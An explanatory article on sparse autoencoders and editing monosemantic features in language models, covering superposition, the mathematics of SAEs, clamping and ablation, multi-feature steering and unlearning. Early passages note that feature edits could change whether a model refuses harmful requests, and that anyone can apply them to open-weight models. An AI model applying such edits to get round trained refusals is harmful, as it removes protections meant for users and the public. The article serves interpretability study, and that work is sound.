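# Editing monosemantic features in language models: control of generated text and the risk of misuse

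## What is a monosemantic feature?

A language model is a neural network that produces text one fragment at a time. Before each fragment it computes long lists of numbers, and certain patterns in those numbers correspond to recognisable concepts, such as a bridge, flattery or a security flaw in code. Researchers call such a pattern a feature. A feature is monosemantic ("of one meaning") to the extent that it responds to a single concept. Feature editing means strengthening or weakening a feature while the model runs, which changes what the model writes without retraining it or changing the prompt. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at the AI company Anthropic raised a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge far above its normal range, and the model, Claude 3 Sonnet, began to describe itself as the bridge.

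The same technique could plausibly do harm. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and an edit strong enough to change how a model describes itself might also change whether it refuses. Editing features requires access to the model's internal numbers, which normally only the developer has for a proprietary model such as Claude. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, so anyone with suitable hardware can edit its features too.

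### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes that vector through a stack of layers. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 96 layers. Attention layers, which move information between token positions, alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each position separately. Researchers usually use "neurons" to mean the individual units in MLP layers. After the last layer, the model turns the result into probabilities for the next token. An activation is the vector the model computes for a token at a given layer.

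*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how each layer takes its input from a running vector for the token, called the residual stream, and adds its output back to it. At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Feature editing is possible because all the layers communicate through this sum, so anything a researcher adds to it partway through the model stays available to every later layer unless one of them cancels it out.

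In theory, a single coordinate of the residual stream should have no special meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, rotate the layers' weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) report that individual coordinates do stand out in practice, and tentatively attribute this to the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights in training. Still, Templeton and colleagues found that their features did not line up closely with any single coordinate, so one has to look beyond single coordinates to find what represents a concept.

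### Concepts as directions, and too many of them

The method rests on two hypotheses. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations. The classic example comes from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as though gender and royalty each had their own direction. If feature 1 has direction $W_1$ and strength $x_1$, and feature 2 has direction $W_2$ and strength $x_2$, the activation is $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$ The hypothesis only concerns how the model represents a concept, so working out whether a text is sarcastic, for example, may still require complicated, nonlinear computation.

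The second hypothesis, superposition, holds that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at exact right angles, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) shows this happening in a tiny network with five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as a pentagon.

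This packing causes interference. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature that is fully on also registers as each of its neighbours at about 0.31 of full strength (the cosine of 72 degrees). A network can tolerate this if its features are sparse, meaning rarely present, because two neighbours then seldom occur together and the nonlinear steps can filter out faint false signals. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that it is uncertain how far findings from a two-dimensional toy model apply to a production model.

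Superposition would explain why real networks contain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found one in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They also tried to get neurons that each respond to one thing by building a model without superposition, and concluded that this does not work for language models. Their counterexample has one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features A, B, C and D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for A alone, the model predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly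 between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, even though the example contains no superposition. The alternative is to leave the model as it is and separate its activations into features afterwards.

### The sparse autoencoder

The usual tool for the untangling is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features drawn from a large set, its dictionary. It has two layers. The first, the encoder, decides how strongly each feature is present:

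$$f_i = \text{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} + c_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation and $f_i$ the strength of feature $i$. The encoder's weights for that feature, $\mathbf{e}_i$, work like a template, and multiplying them with $\mathbf{x}$ measures how well the activation matches. The bias $c_i$ sets a threshold, and the ReLU function replaces any negative result with zero, so that a feature below its threshold is entirely off. The second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the $F$ features:

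$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + f_1\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F\mathbf{d}_F$$

The reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ starts from a fixed baseline (the bias $\mathbf{b}$). To this the decoder adds each active feature's own vector $\mathbf{d}_i$, scaled by the strength $f_i$. That vector gives the feature direction, the thing an editor later pushes along. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small, on average over a great many activations:

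$$L = |\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}|^2 + \lambda\,\big(f_1|\mathbf{d}_1| + f_2|\mathbf{d}_2| + \dots + f_F|\mathbf{d}_F|\big)$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second penalizes every active feature in proportion to its strength, with weight $\lambda$, which pushes the SAE to reconstruct each activation with as few features as it can. The penalty includes the length of the decoder vector, $|\mathbf{d}_i|$, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking $f_i$ and lengthening the vector to compensate.

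This method depends on sparsity because an activation with a few thousand numbers normally cannot determine the strengths of millions of features unless nearly all of those strengths are zero. Solving the problem exactly is computationally intractable, and an SAE only approximates a solution. Bricken and colleagues saw an advantage in this, because a more powerful method might find features that the language model itself cannot use.

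The SAE's loss has no term for concepts, and the SAE is trained without labels or information about what the model goes on to write. A person or another model names a unit afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and proposing what they have in common. "The Golden Gate Bridge feature" is therefore a hypothesis about one unit. The word "feature" also has no settled definition. *Toy Models* considers three (any function of the input, any property a human can interpret, and anything to which a large enough network would devote a neuron) but does not commit to one. Work on editing mostly avoids the question by treating one SAE unit as one feature.

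### The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries

Bricken and colleagues worked with a one-layer model with 512 neurons and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features. Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream at the model's midpoint, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In all three, on average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

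That leaves up to 35% unexplained, and nobody can boost or suppress a feature that the dictionary does not contain. The larger SAEs also have far fewer working features than their sizes suggest. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. By that test, about 2% of the features were dead in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left the 34-million-feature dictionary with about 12 million working features. A feature for a very rare concept could fail this test and still be useful, but Templeton and colleagues treated the dead features mainly as a defect that better training might reduce.

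The features that did work mostly didn't correspond to single neurons. For 82% of a random sample from the smallest SAE, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. A neuron is a physical unit of the model, while a feature direction generally draws on many units. Templeton and colleagues also had another model, Claude 3 Opus, write explanations for 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then use those explanations to predict activations on new text. By this test, the features were significantly more interpretable than the neurons.

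A contrastive direction is another kind of object, although researchers can edit a model with it in much the same way. They compute it by running the model on two sets of examples, one with the concept and one without, and taking the difference between the activations. The simplest case is subtracting the word vector for "woman" from the one for "man" to get a gender direction. This method requires labelled examples but no SAE. However, the researcher has to know beforehand which concept to look for, and the direction also includes any other differences between the two sets.

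A feature is active or inactive on a particular token in a text. This distinguishes it from a fact stored in the weights, which are the parameters set during training and are the same for every prompt. Boosting or suppressing a feature for a city does not add or delete any stored information about that city, and the model behaves as it did before once the edit stops.

### A matter of degree

The best of these features are very specific. One in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to bugs in Python, C and Scheme, including division by zero and invalid input, but not to typos in English prose. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the SAE was trained only on activations from text.

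Features match their labels less well when they are weakly active. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Opus to grade about a thousand activations for each of four features, on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (cleanly identifies the text). Strong activations almost always fitted the label. Among the weak ones, the bridge feature was active on other San Francisco landmarks, and a feature for transit infrastructure was active on repair instructions about which through-holes to use. Weak activation may encode low confidence or a related idea, or it could result from interference or a failure of the SAE, and the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. Templeton and colleagues had also picked the four features because they were easy to interpret, so the average feature probably does worse. The grades also don't show how often a feature is inactive when its concept is present, which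 proved much harder to measure.

A larger SAE can lose features for general concepts, because features split as the SAE grows. A single San Francisco feature in the 1-million dictionary became two in the 4-million one and eleven in the 34-million one. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a simpler example, in which a feature for punctuation splits into features for question marks, full stops and commas. Each of these is interpretable, but the dictionary no longer has a feature for punctuation in general, even though the model may still use that concept. The same paper cites a finding that when researchers double the size of an SAE, only a third of the features in the larger one represent new concepts.

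Absorption is a subtler version of the problem, in which the general feature remains but fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover. A feature for words that begin with L might not activate on one particular L-word because a feature for that word already carries the first-letter information. The sparsity penalty encourages this because it is lower for one active feature than for two. *A is for Absorption* (2024) measured the effect with first-letter features in published SAEs for Google's open-weight Gemma models, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports mean rates of up to about 0.35 in some dictionaries, but cautions that absorption was measured against directions fitted to labelled data, which may not be the units the model uses.

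*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) argues, partly from evidence of splitting, that a large enough dictionary will not produce a single correct list of features. Early work on SAEs had raised the hope that it would. Paulo and Belrose found that even SAEs of the same size, trained on the same data and the same layer, tend to learn different features.

Some concepts have no feature at all. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Rarity explains much of this. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with roughly a billion working features before it got its own. Several features may still represent the concept together (a feature for large non-capital cities plus one for New York state would pick out New York City),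 but anyone who wants to edit that concept has no single feature to turn up or down.

### Measuring it

Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, tried to put a number on all this. Their Feature Monosemanticity Score starts from texts labelled for whether a concept is present. They train a decision tree to predict the label from the SAE's features, and record the accuracy $a_0$ of the single best feature. Next they remove that feature and train again. If the concept really sat in one place, accuracy should now drop to the 0.5 of a coin toss, so the "local" part of the score is $2(a_0 - a_1)$, where $a_1$ is the accuracy after the removal. Finally they let the tree use more and more features alongside the best one. The "global" part is 1 minus the average improvement this brings. For one concept, the score is

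$$\text{FMS@1} = a_0 \times \frac{\text{local} + \text{global}}{2}$$

and a perfectly monosemantic feature gets 1. A published SAE for Meta's Llama 3 had $a_0 = 0.75$, a local part of 0.10 and a global part of 0.79 in their worked example, which comes to about a third (they report 0.34).

In their main experiment, Härle and colleagues trained their own SAEs on Llama 3 8B and tested them on toxicity, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of personal information. An ordinary SAE scored 0.27 on average. Removing its best feature had little effect (the local part of the score was 0.02) because other features carried much the same information. A "guided" SAE, trained with the labels so that each concept got its own unit, averaged 0.52. To match the accuracy of that one unit, the ordinary SAE needed 41 features on average, and more than 750 for some concepts, including telephone numbers.

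The best single feature was right 70% of the time, even though the total score was only 0.27. That score is low partly because of the formula, which would give 0.25 to a concept that no feature tracks at all ($a_0$ of 0.5, a local part of 0, a global part of 1). The ordinary SAE was also not very sparse. It kept 2,048 of its 24,576 features active at once, compared with fewer than 300 out of millions in Claude 3 Sonnet, so it was under less pressure in training to keep concepts apart. Toxicity is also a broad notion that may never have had a single direction. Even with these caveats, the results show that for an ordinary SAE, the best feature for a concept is often just one of many that carry it.

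*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result on a different question, how well a unit's activation level distinguishes several concepts. The score runs from 0 (the levels for different concepts overlap completely) to 1 (they never overlap). Across five labelled datasets, the raw coordinates of the open-weight model Gemma-2-2B scored between 0.31 and 0.41, and SAE features between 0.43 and 0.71. In a test with four parts of speech, all four shared about 38% of the most active units in the raw model and still shared about 18% in the smaller SAE. The larger SAE did better on every dataset, which seems to conflict with the evidence that absorption gets worse with width. Both results can hold because the separability score is highest for any unit that is active for only one of the tested concepts. It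 therefore rewards narrow features, and a wider dictionary can gain many of these while its general features fail to activate in more of the cases they should cover.

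## How does an edit boost or suppress a feature?

To edit a feature, software interrupts the model after a chosen layer, shifts the activation along the feature direction, and passes the result to the remaining layers. The operations below differ in how far they shift the activation and whether that distance depends on how active the feature already was. In the formulas, $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation, $\mathbf{d}$ is the feature direction scaled to length 1, and $f(\mathbf{x})$ is the feature's strength as computed by the SAE's encoder.

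### The operations

The simplest edit adds a fixed multiple of the direction:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + a\,\mathbf{d}$$

A positive $a$ boosts the feature and a negative one suppresses it, by the same amount at every edited token. Raw values of $a$ are hard to compare across features, because some features naturally have much higher values than others. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), which boosts features for particular languages, therefore expresses $a$ as a multiple of the highest value the feature reached in a multilingual collection of texts.

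Clamping fixes the feature at a chosen value $c$:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \big(c - f(\mathbf{x})\big)\,\mathbf{d}$$

To do this, Templeton and colleagues split the activation into the SAE's reconstruction and an error term, the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. They change one feature from $f(\mathbf{x})$ to $c$ in the reconstruction and add the error back unchanged. The other terms cancel, giving the formula above. Without the error term, the model would lose that part of the activation even if nobody edited a feature.

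Clamping a feature to a fixed value can suppress it where it is already strong, even when the edit is meant as a boost. Adding a positive amount avoids this. Suppose a feature for weddings is at 0 in a recipe and at 6 in a bride's speech. Adding 3 raises it to 3 and 9. Clamping it to 5 raises it in the recipe but lowers it from 6 to 5 in the speech. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses addition for this reason.

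Rescaling multiplies the feature's existing strength by a factor $k$:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (k-1)\,f(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}$$

Rescaling a feature changes nothing where the feature is off, so it can make the speech more wedding-like but can't bring weddings into the recipe. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) tested rescaling because amplifying an existing signal might do less damage than a clamp. Rescaling could still degrade general performance, and the edited model became far more likely to pick option C on a multiple-choice test.

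Setting a feature to zero, often called ablation, is the special case $c = 0$ or $k = 0$. An editor can also clamp a feature to a negative strength, which the SAE's encoder never produces for any text. This pushes the activation backwards along $\mathbf{d}$.

Editors can make a negative clamp conditional, so that it acts only on tokens where the feature is active and leaves other text alone. This requires the feature to be off elsewhere. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reports that at most 19% of the features ever reached exactly zero in its data, which is surprisingly low for a sparse code. The paper raises the threshold at which its clamp starts.

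Projecting the direction out needs no encoder:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - (\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{d})\,\mathbf{d}$$

Projection removes everything that lies along $\mathbf{d}$, while zeroing removes only the amount the encoder assigns to the feature. For example, if the encoder's threshold subtracts 0.5, an activation with 2 units along $\mathbf{d}$ gets a feature strength of 1.5, and zeroing leaves 0.5 behind. But projection also removes the shared part of any other feature whose direction overlaps with $\mathbf{d}$, even when the target feature is off.

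### A worked example

Suppose a model has only two dimensions, with a feature direction $\mathbf{d} = (0.6, 0.8)$ and an activation $\mathbf{x} = (2, 1)$. For simplicity, let the encoder compute the feature's value as $f(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{d}$, which is $1.2 + 0.8 = 2$. Assume the highest observed value of this feature is 4.

| Edit | New activation | Amount along $\mathbf{d}$ | Length |
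|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2 | 2.2 |
| Clamp to 5 (here the same as adding 3) | (3.8, 3.4) | 5 | 5.1 |
| Clamp to 0 (here the same as projecting out) | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 1.0 |
| Clamp to −2 | (−0.4, −2.2) | −2 | 2.2 |
| Clamp to 20 | (12.8, 15.4) | 20 | 20.0 |

The third row shows what remains when the feature is removed, a vector of length 1 at right angles to $\mathbf{d}$. Every edit in the table leaves this remainder unchanged. It represents everything else the model has computed at that token, such as information about the sentence's grammar and the question being asked.

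The last row clamps the feature to five times its observed maximum, which makes the activation about nine times as long. Transformer layers usually rescale the residual stream to a standard length before using it. After rescaling, the remainder's share of the total length falls from 0.45 (1 divided by 2.2) to 0.05. The later layers receive almost the same vector at every token, with only a faint trace of the other information. They received no such inputs in training. The model's text then tends to become repetitive or incoherent.

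Clamping a feature to a high value also increases interference. In the pentagon from the previous section, a feature clamped to 20 would register on each neighbour as about 6, above either neighbour's normal maximum. That is too strong for the later layers to filter out, so they would respond to concepts that nobody meant to boost.

Real models tolerate larger multiples than this example suggests. Here, the feature makes up most of the activation, but a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet shares the activation with up to a few hundred others, so multiplying it distorts the total less. When Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum, the model still wrote sentences. At around a hundred times the maximum, it typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

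### Layer, tokens and strength

An editor must first choose a layer, and usually needs an SAE trained on it. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle of the model because they expected to find abstract features there. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EasyEdit2*, a software package for steering, advise that middle-to-late layers generally work better, possibly because the early layers have not yet formed the concept, while an edit near the end leaves few layers to turn it into coherent text. Some editors change several layers at once. The work on language features does this on the grounds that the features for one language naturally occur together.

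The second choice is which tokens to edit. Templeton and colleagues edited all of them. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) edits only while the model is writing its answer, and *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) trains directions for use on the prompt alone. An edit to the prompt changes how the model interprets the request, and it affects the answer only through the attention layers, which carry information forward from earlier tokens. An edit to the answer directly affects every new token. The effect also compounds, because each word about weddings becomes part of the text that the model continues.

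The strength of an edit is the hardest setting to choose. *From Black Box to Controller* (2026) amplified SAE features in GPT-2 at four strengths to make its text more positive. After neutral prompts, the unedited model wrote positive text 50% of the time. The share rose to 72% at the weakest setting, 98% at the next, and 99% at the two strongest. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, was 29 without the edit and 27, 34, 86 and 126 at the four strengths. Going from the second setting to the strongest raised the share of positive text by about one percentage point but nearly quadrupled the perplexity.

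The right edit strength for one feature or model doesn't carry over to another. In a cover-letter task, *Breaking the Block* (2025) found that moderately boosting one feature in the open-weight model Qwen gave fuller and better-structured answers. Stronger boosting made the model switch languages and then repeat itself. Llama's output degraded at much lower strengths. Xu and colleagues warn that results do not rise smoothly with strength and can peak at several different strengths.

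In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose the strength separately for each feature, from twenty candidates. Earlier work on AxBench, a benchmark for steering, had used one strength for all features. On AxBench, another model grades each answer for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The total is the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is zero if any grade is zero, so edits that are too weak or too strong score poorly. Jørgensen and Hansen's SAE edits scored close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. They also selected and labelled the features in a new way, so the choice of strength alone doesn't explain the improvement.

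### Editing several features at once

Templeton and colleagues usually had to clamp a feature outside its observed range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because related features normally activate together, while the edit moves only one. *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (Soo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces FGAA, a method that moves a group of features together.

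For a topic such as weddings, FGAA runs the SAE on a set of texts about weddings, $X^+$, and a set about other things, $X^-$. It averages every feature's strength over each set and takes the difference:

$$\mathbf{v} = \text{mean of } f(\mathbf{x}) \text{ over } X^+ \;-\; \text{mean of } f(\mathbf{x}) \text{ over } X^-$$

This applies the contrastive method to SAE features, so each entry in $\mathbf{v}$ has a label that a person can inspect. FGAA then removes features active on more than 1% of tokens, which mostly track general properties of text, and features that respond mainly to the start-of-text marker. It keeps the strongest few of the remaining features.

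FGAA uses a linear model, fitted beforehand, to predict how adding a given vector will change the features. From this model, it calculates a vector that should produce the wanted changes, rather than taking the more obvious step of adding up the target features' directions. It then adds a multiple of the calculated vector at every token.

Soo and colleagues tested the method in two Gemma models on nine goals, including London, weddings, French and praise. Each edited model continued the words "I think" a hundred times, and another model scored how well the continuations met the goal and how coherent they were. The product of the two scores runs from 0 to 1.

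| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| One SAE feature's direction | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Contrastive direction | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| SAE-TS (one feature, using the linear model) | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| FGAA | 0.47 | 0.40 |

FGAA performed best on eight of the nine goals in the smaller model but only four in the larger one. In the smaller model, adding the London feature's own direction scored 0.004, while SAE-TS, aiming at the same feature through the linear model, scored 0.56. The direction that the SAE uses to write a feature is evidently not always the best one to add. All four methods, including FGAA, damaged performance on general knowledge tests once the strength of the edit passed a certain point.

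### Temporary and lasting edits

These edits normally end when the software stops intervening, but a constant addition is easy to make permanent. A layer that writes to the residual stream can end with a step that multiplies some internal vector $\mathbf{h}$ by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a bias $\mathbf{b}$, a vector that is the same for every token. If an editor replaces $\mathbf{b}$ with $\mathbf{b} + a\mathbf{d}$, the layer performs the edit itself:

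$$W\mathbf{h} + (\mathbf{b} + a\,\mathbf{d}) = (W\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}) + a\,\mathbf{d}$$

A model with the edit stored in a bias runs without an SAE or special software, and anyone who copies its parameters also copies the edit. Some models have no biases, so the editor has to add one. This method only works for edits that apply to every token, because a bias adds the same values to the tokens of the prompt and the answer.

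A clamp can't be implemented as a fixed bias, because the amount it adds, $c - f(\mathbf{x})$, varies from token to token. Clamping a feature to 5 adds 3 units where the feature is at 2, adds 5 where it is off, and subtracts 1 where it is at 6. Clamping and rescaling therefore both require running the encoder on each activation to compute $f(\mathbf{x})$.

### Why suppression is not boosting in reverse

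In the formula for addition, suppressing a feature differs from boosting it only in sign, but the effects on the text are not symmetrical. Boosting the wedding feature gives the model a specific topic to write about, while suppressing it rules out that topic without indicating which other topic should replace it.

Soo and colleagues had this problem when they let FGAA suppress features as well as boost them. For the goal of praise, the features to boost were mostly related, such as encouragement, admiration and good wishes. Those to suppress included crime terms, sarcasm, tiredness and possessive pronouns, which share little except that they were less active in the examples of praise. Suppressing them all risks removing patterns that ordinary prose needs. Suppression often made the results worse, and the final version of FGAA omits it. The detailed comparison covers only two goals, with ten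 samples per setting, so it is suggestive at best.

The asymmetry also appears when researchers try to replace one answer with another. In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), edits to randomly chosen features removed the original answer in 74 to 88% of cases in most of the domains tested, but almost never produced the intended new one. Because almost any sufficiently large disturbance can remove an answer, its disappearance is weak evidence that the editor found the right features.

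Suppression works more predictably when the concept has a clear opposite. For example, code without a particular bug is much more specific than text without weddings. When the feature for coding errors was clamped to a large negative value, Claude 3 Sonnet predicted the output that a faulty program would have given without its bug.

#### Other features carry the same content

Setting a single feature to zero often changes nothing. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, studied a feature that responds to natural selection and adaptation, and a biology question whose correct answer strongly activated it. With the feature set to zero, a small Gemma model still gave the correct answer with over 99% probability. The answer changed only when they clamped the feature well below zero. When they clamped it to roughly minus two times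 its highest observed value, the model gave one particular wrong answer with over 99% probability, and its scores on unrelated subjects did not drop much.

Setting a feature to a negative value suppresses a concept more than setting it to zero, most likely because several features carry the same information. Härle and colleagues found this redundancy when they removed the best feature for a concept and could still detect the concept almost as well. A feature set to zero contributes nothing, but related features still contribute. A negative value also cancels some of their contribution, because related features tend to have overlapping directions.

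Results from editing groups of features fit this account. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) improves steering by adding features similar to those already selected. For suppressing a subject, *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) found that about 20 features gave the best compromise between removing knowledge of that subject and preserving knowledge of others. Ten features sometimes left too much knowledge in place, while thirty began to harm other subjects when the clamp was strong.

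Redundancy can also be wrongly blamed for a failed edit. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) set four features to zero to stop a behaviour that the model had picked up from training texts warning against it. The behaviour still appeared 88% of the time, which the paper attributes to other features and pathways taking over. But boosting the same four features had no significant effect either, so they may not have been driving the behaviour.

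Other parts of the model can also offset a removal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers disable one attention layer, another increases its contribution. It left open whether the same happens with features. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the parts that compensate were already active before the removal. They had four language models judge statements true or false, and in each model traced more than half of the effect to one or two neurons. They then weakened that signal in graded steps and measured the responses of 81 units that it can reach. Of these, 52 opposed the signal in proportion to its size. Weakening the signal therefore also weakens the opposition to it, and the behaviour changes less than expected. Lines fitted to three of the steps predicted the others fairly well. The experiment edited neurons and similar units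 rather than SAE features, but an SAE feature feeds into the same later layers and could well be offset in the same way.

A negative clamp may also work for some reason other than suppressing the chosen feature. To test this, Farrell and colleagues kept the original features as triggers but pushed the model's activations along the directions of randomly chosen features. In one Gemma model, the random directions removed much less biology knowledge and did more general damage, so the original directions mattered. In the other, the random directions worked about as well as the original ones, so the original edit may have just disrupted the model whenever biology came up.

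#### Partial attenuation

An editor who wants to suppress a concept can also turn its features down selectively. Fereidouni and colleagues propose a method for this, Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities (APP), which relies on the fact that a feature shared by several concepts may still run at different levels for each. Let $z$ be the feature's current strength and $p(z \mid m)$ the frequency of that strength in texts about concept $m$. If all the concepts are equally common, the probability that this activation comes from the target concept is

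$$\pi(z) = \frac{p(z \mid \text{target})}{\sum_m p(z \mid m)}, \qquad z' = \big(1 - \pi(z)\big)\,z$$

Suppose the target is sports, one of four categories of news. If the feature's strength is equally common in all four, $\pi = 0.25$ and the feature keeps three quarters of its value. If that strength is nine times as common in sports as in the other three together, $\pi = 0.9$ and the feature keeps a tenth. APP ignores values more than 2.5 standard deviations from the feature's average for the target concept, because its estimates are unreliable there.

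Fereidouni and colleagues measured how much further accuracy fell on the target concept than on the others. On news articles, with one of the wider SAEs, zeroing the most active features and APP both gave a difference of 0.60, but zeroing raised perplexity by 4.8 and APP by only 0.2. In a test with parts of speech, zeroing damaged every category equally. Across the 25 combinations of dataset and representation in Gemma-2-2B, APP always raised perplexity the least, but AURA, a rival method that scales down each unit by a fixed factor, gave the largest difference in accuracy more often than APP.

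Comparing APP with the zeroing baseline doesn't isolate the effect of partial suppression, because APP can adjust every unit in the layer, whereas zeroing changes only the most active ones. Adaptive dampening allows a cleaner comparison, since it also targets highly active units but turns them down instead of off. On the same news articles, it gave a difference of 0.59 and raised perplexity by 0.4, so partial suppression kept its advantage. These results don't contradict Farrell and colleagues, who zeroed a single feature and saw no effect. Zeroing a whole group does have an effect, but it also removes whatever else those features represented.

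### Other ways to change a model's behaviour

Prompting, fine-tuning and fact editing can produce some of the same changes in behaviour, but they act on different parts of the system and need different kinds of access.

| Method | What it changes | Access it needs | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input text | Permission to send text | While the instruction stays in the input |
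| Feature edit at run time | Activations at chosen layers and tokens | The model's activations and, usually, an SAE | While the software applies it |
| Feature edit stored as a bias | One bias vector | The model's weights | Until someone reverses it |
| Fine-tuning | Many weights, through further training | The weights or a developer's training service, plus examples | Until someone retrains or restores the model |
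| Fact editing | Weights, to alter a specific fact | The model's weights | Until someone reverses it |

Prompting needs the least access and is often the most effective. In Jørgensen and Hansen's tests, SAE edits still worked less well than a prompt that told the model to include the concept. They point out that the comparison is somewhat unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions. Which method works better also depends on the task. When Xu and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B towards positive sentiment, 73% of outputs were positive with a contrastive direction, 67% with an automatically written prompt and 59% without steering. Activation edits also have a continuous setting for strength, which a prompt lacks.

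Fine-tuning can change how later layers respond to a feature, while editing the feature itself does not. *Learning from Negative Examples* fine-tuned a model with certain features held at zero, which removed a behaviour that had survived zeroing the same features at run time. The model had to learn without those features, and the change remained in its weights, with a modest loss of general coding ability.

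Fact editing has a narrower target than feature editing, such as the name of a country's president, and changes the weights so that the model gives the new answer from then on. A feature edit leaves the stored knowledge in place, and that knowledge may be recoverable even while the edit is active. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) found that answers suppressed by a clamp remained almost entirely recoverable from the rest of the activation.

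## Does a feature's label predict what the edit will do?

A feature's label usually gives the right general topic, but it doesn't reliably predict what an edit will do. Researchers write labels by looking at the texts that activate a feature, so they need to test separately how the feature affects the model's output. In Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, boosting a feature labelled as awareness of gender bias made the model's answers more biased about gender, and also about age. The results depend heavily on how an editor chooses features, and much of the dispute over whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are useful for steering is about that choice.

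### Searching a dictionary

Nobody can read through millions of features, so an editor needs a way to find the ones that matter for a concept. Templeton and colleagues mainly searched with prompts about the concept, sometimes using a single prompt and looking at which features were most active on it. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features responded to the bridge itself, the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu. All five look relevant, but their activity on this prompt doesn't show which one would make the model talk about the bridge.

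The most active features often track punctuation, syntax or some other detail of the prompt. To screen these out, Templeton and colleagues kept only the features that were active on all of several prompts about the same concept, and dropped any that were also active on contrasting prompts. The contrasting prompts mattered most for images, because some features respond to almost any picture. When they searched for features of a Golden Gate Bridge image, they excluded any that were also active on an image of Taylor Swift.

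With enough labelled examples, a classifier can do the comparison. In one case, Templeton and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to feature activity on secure and vulnerable code to find the features that best separated the two.

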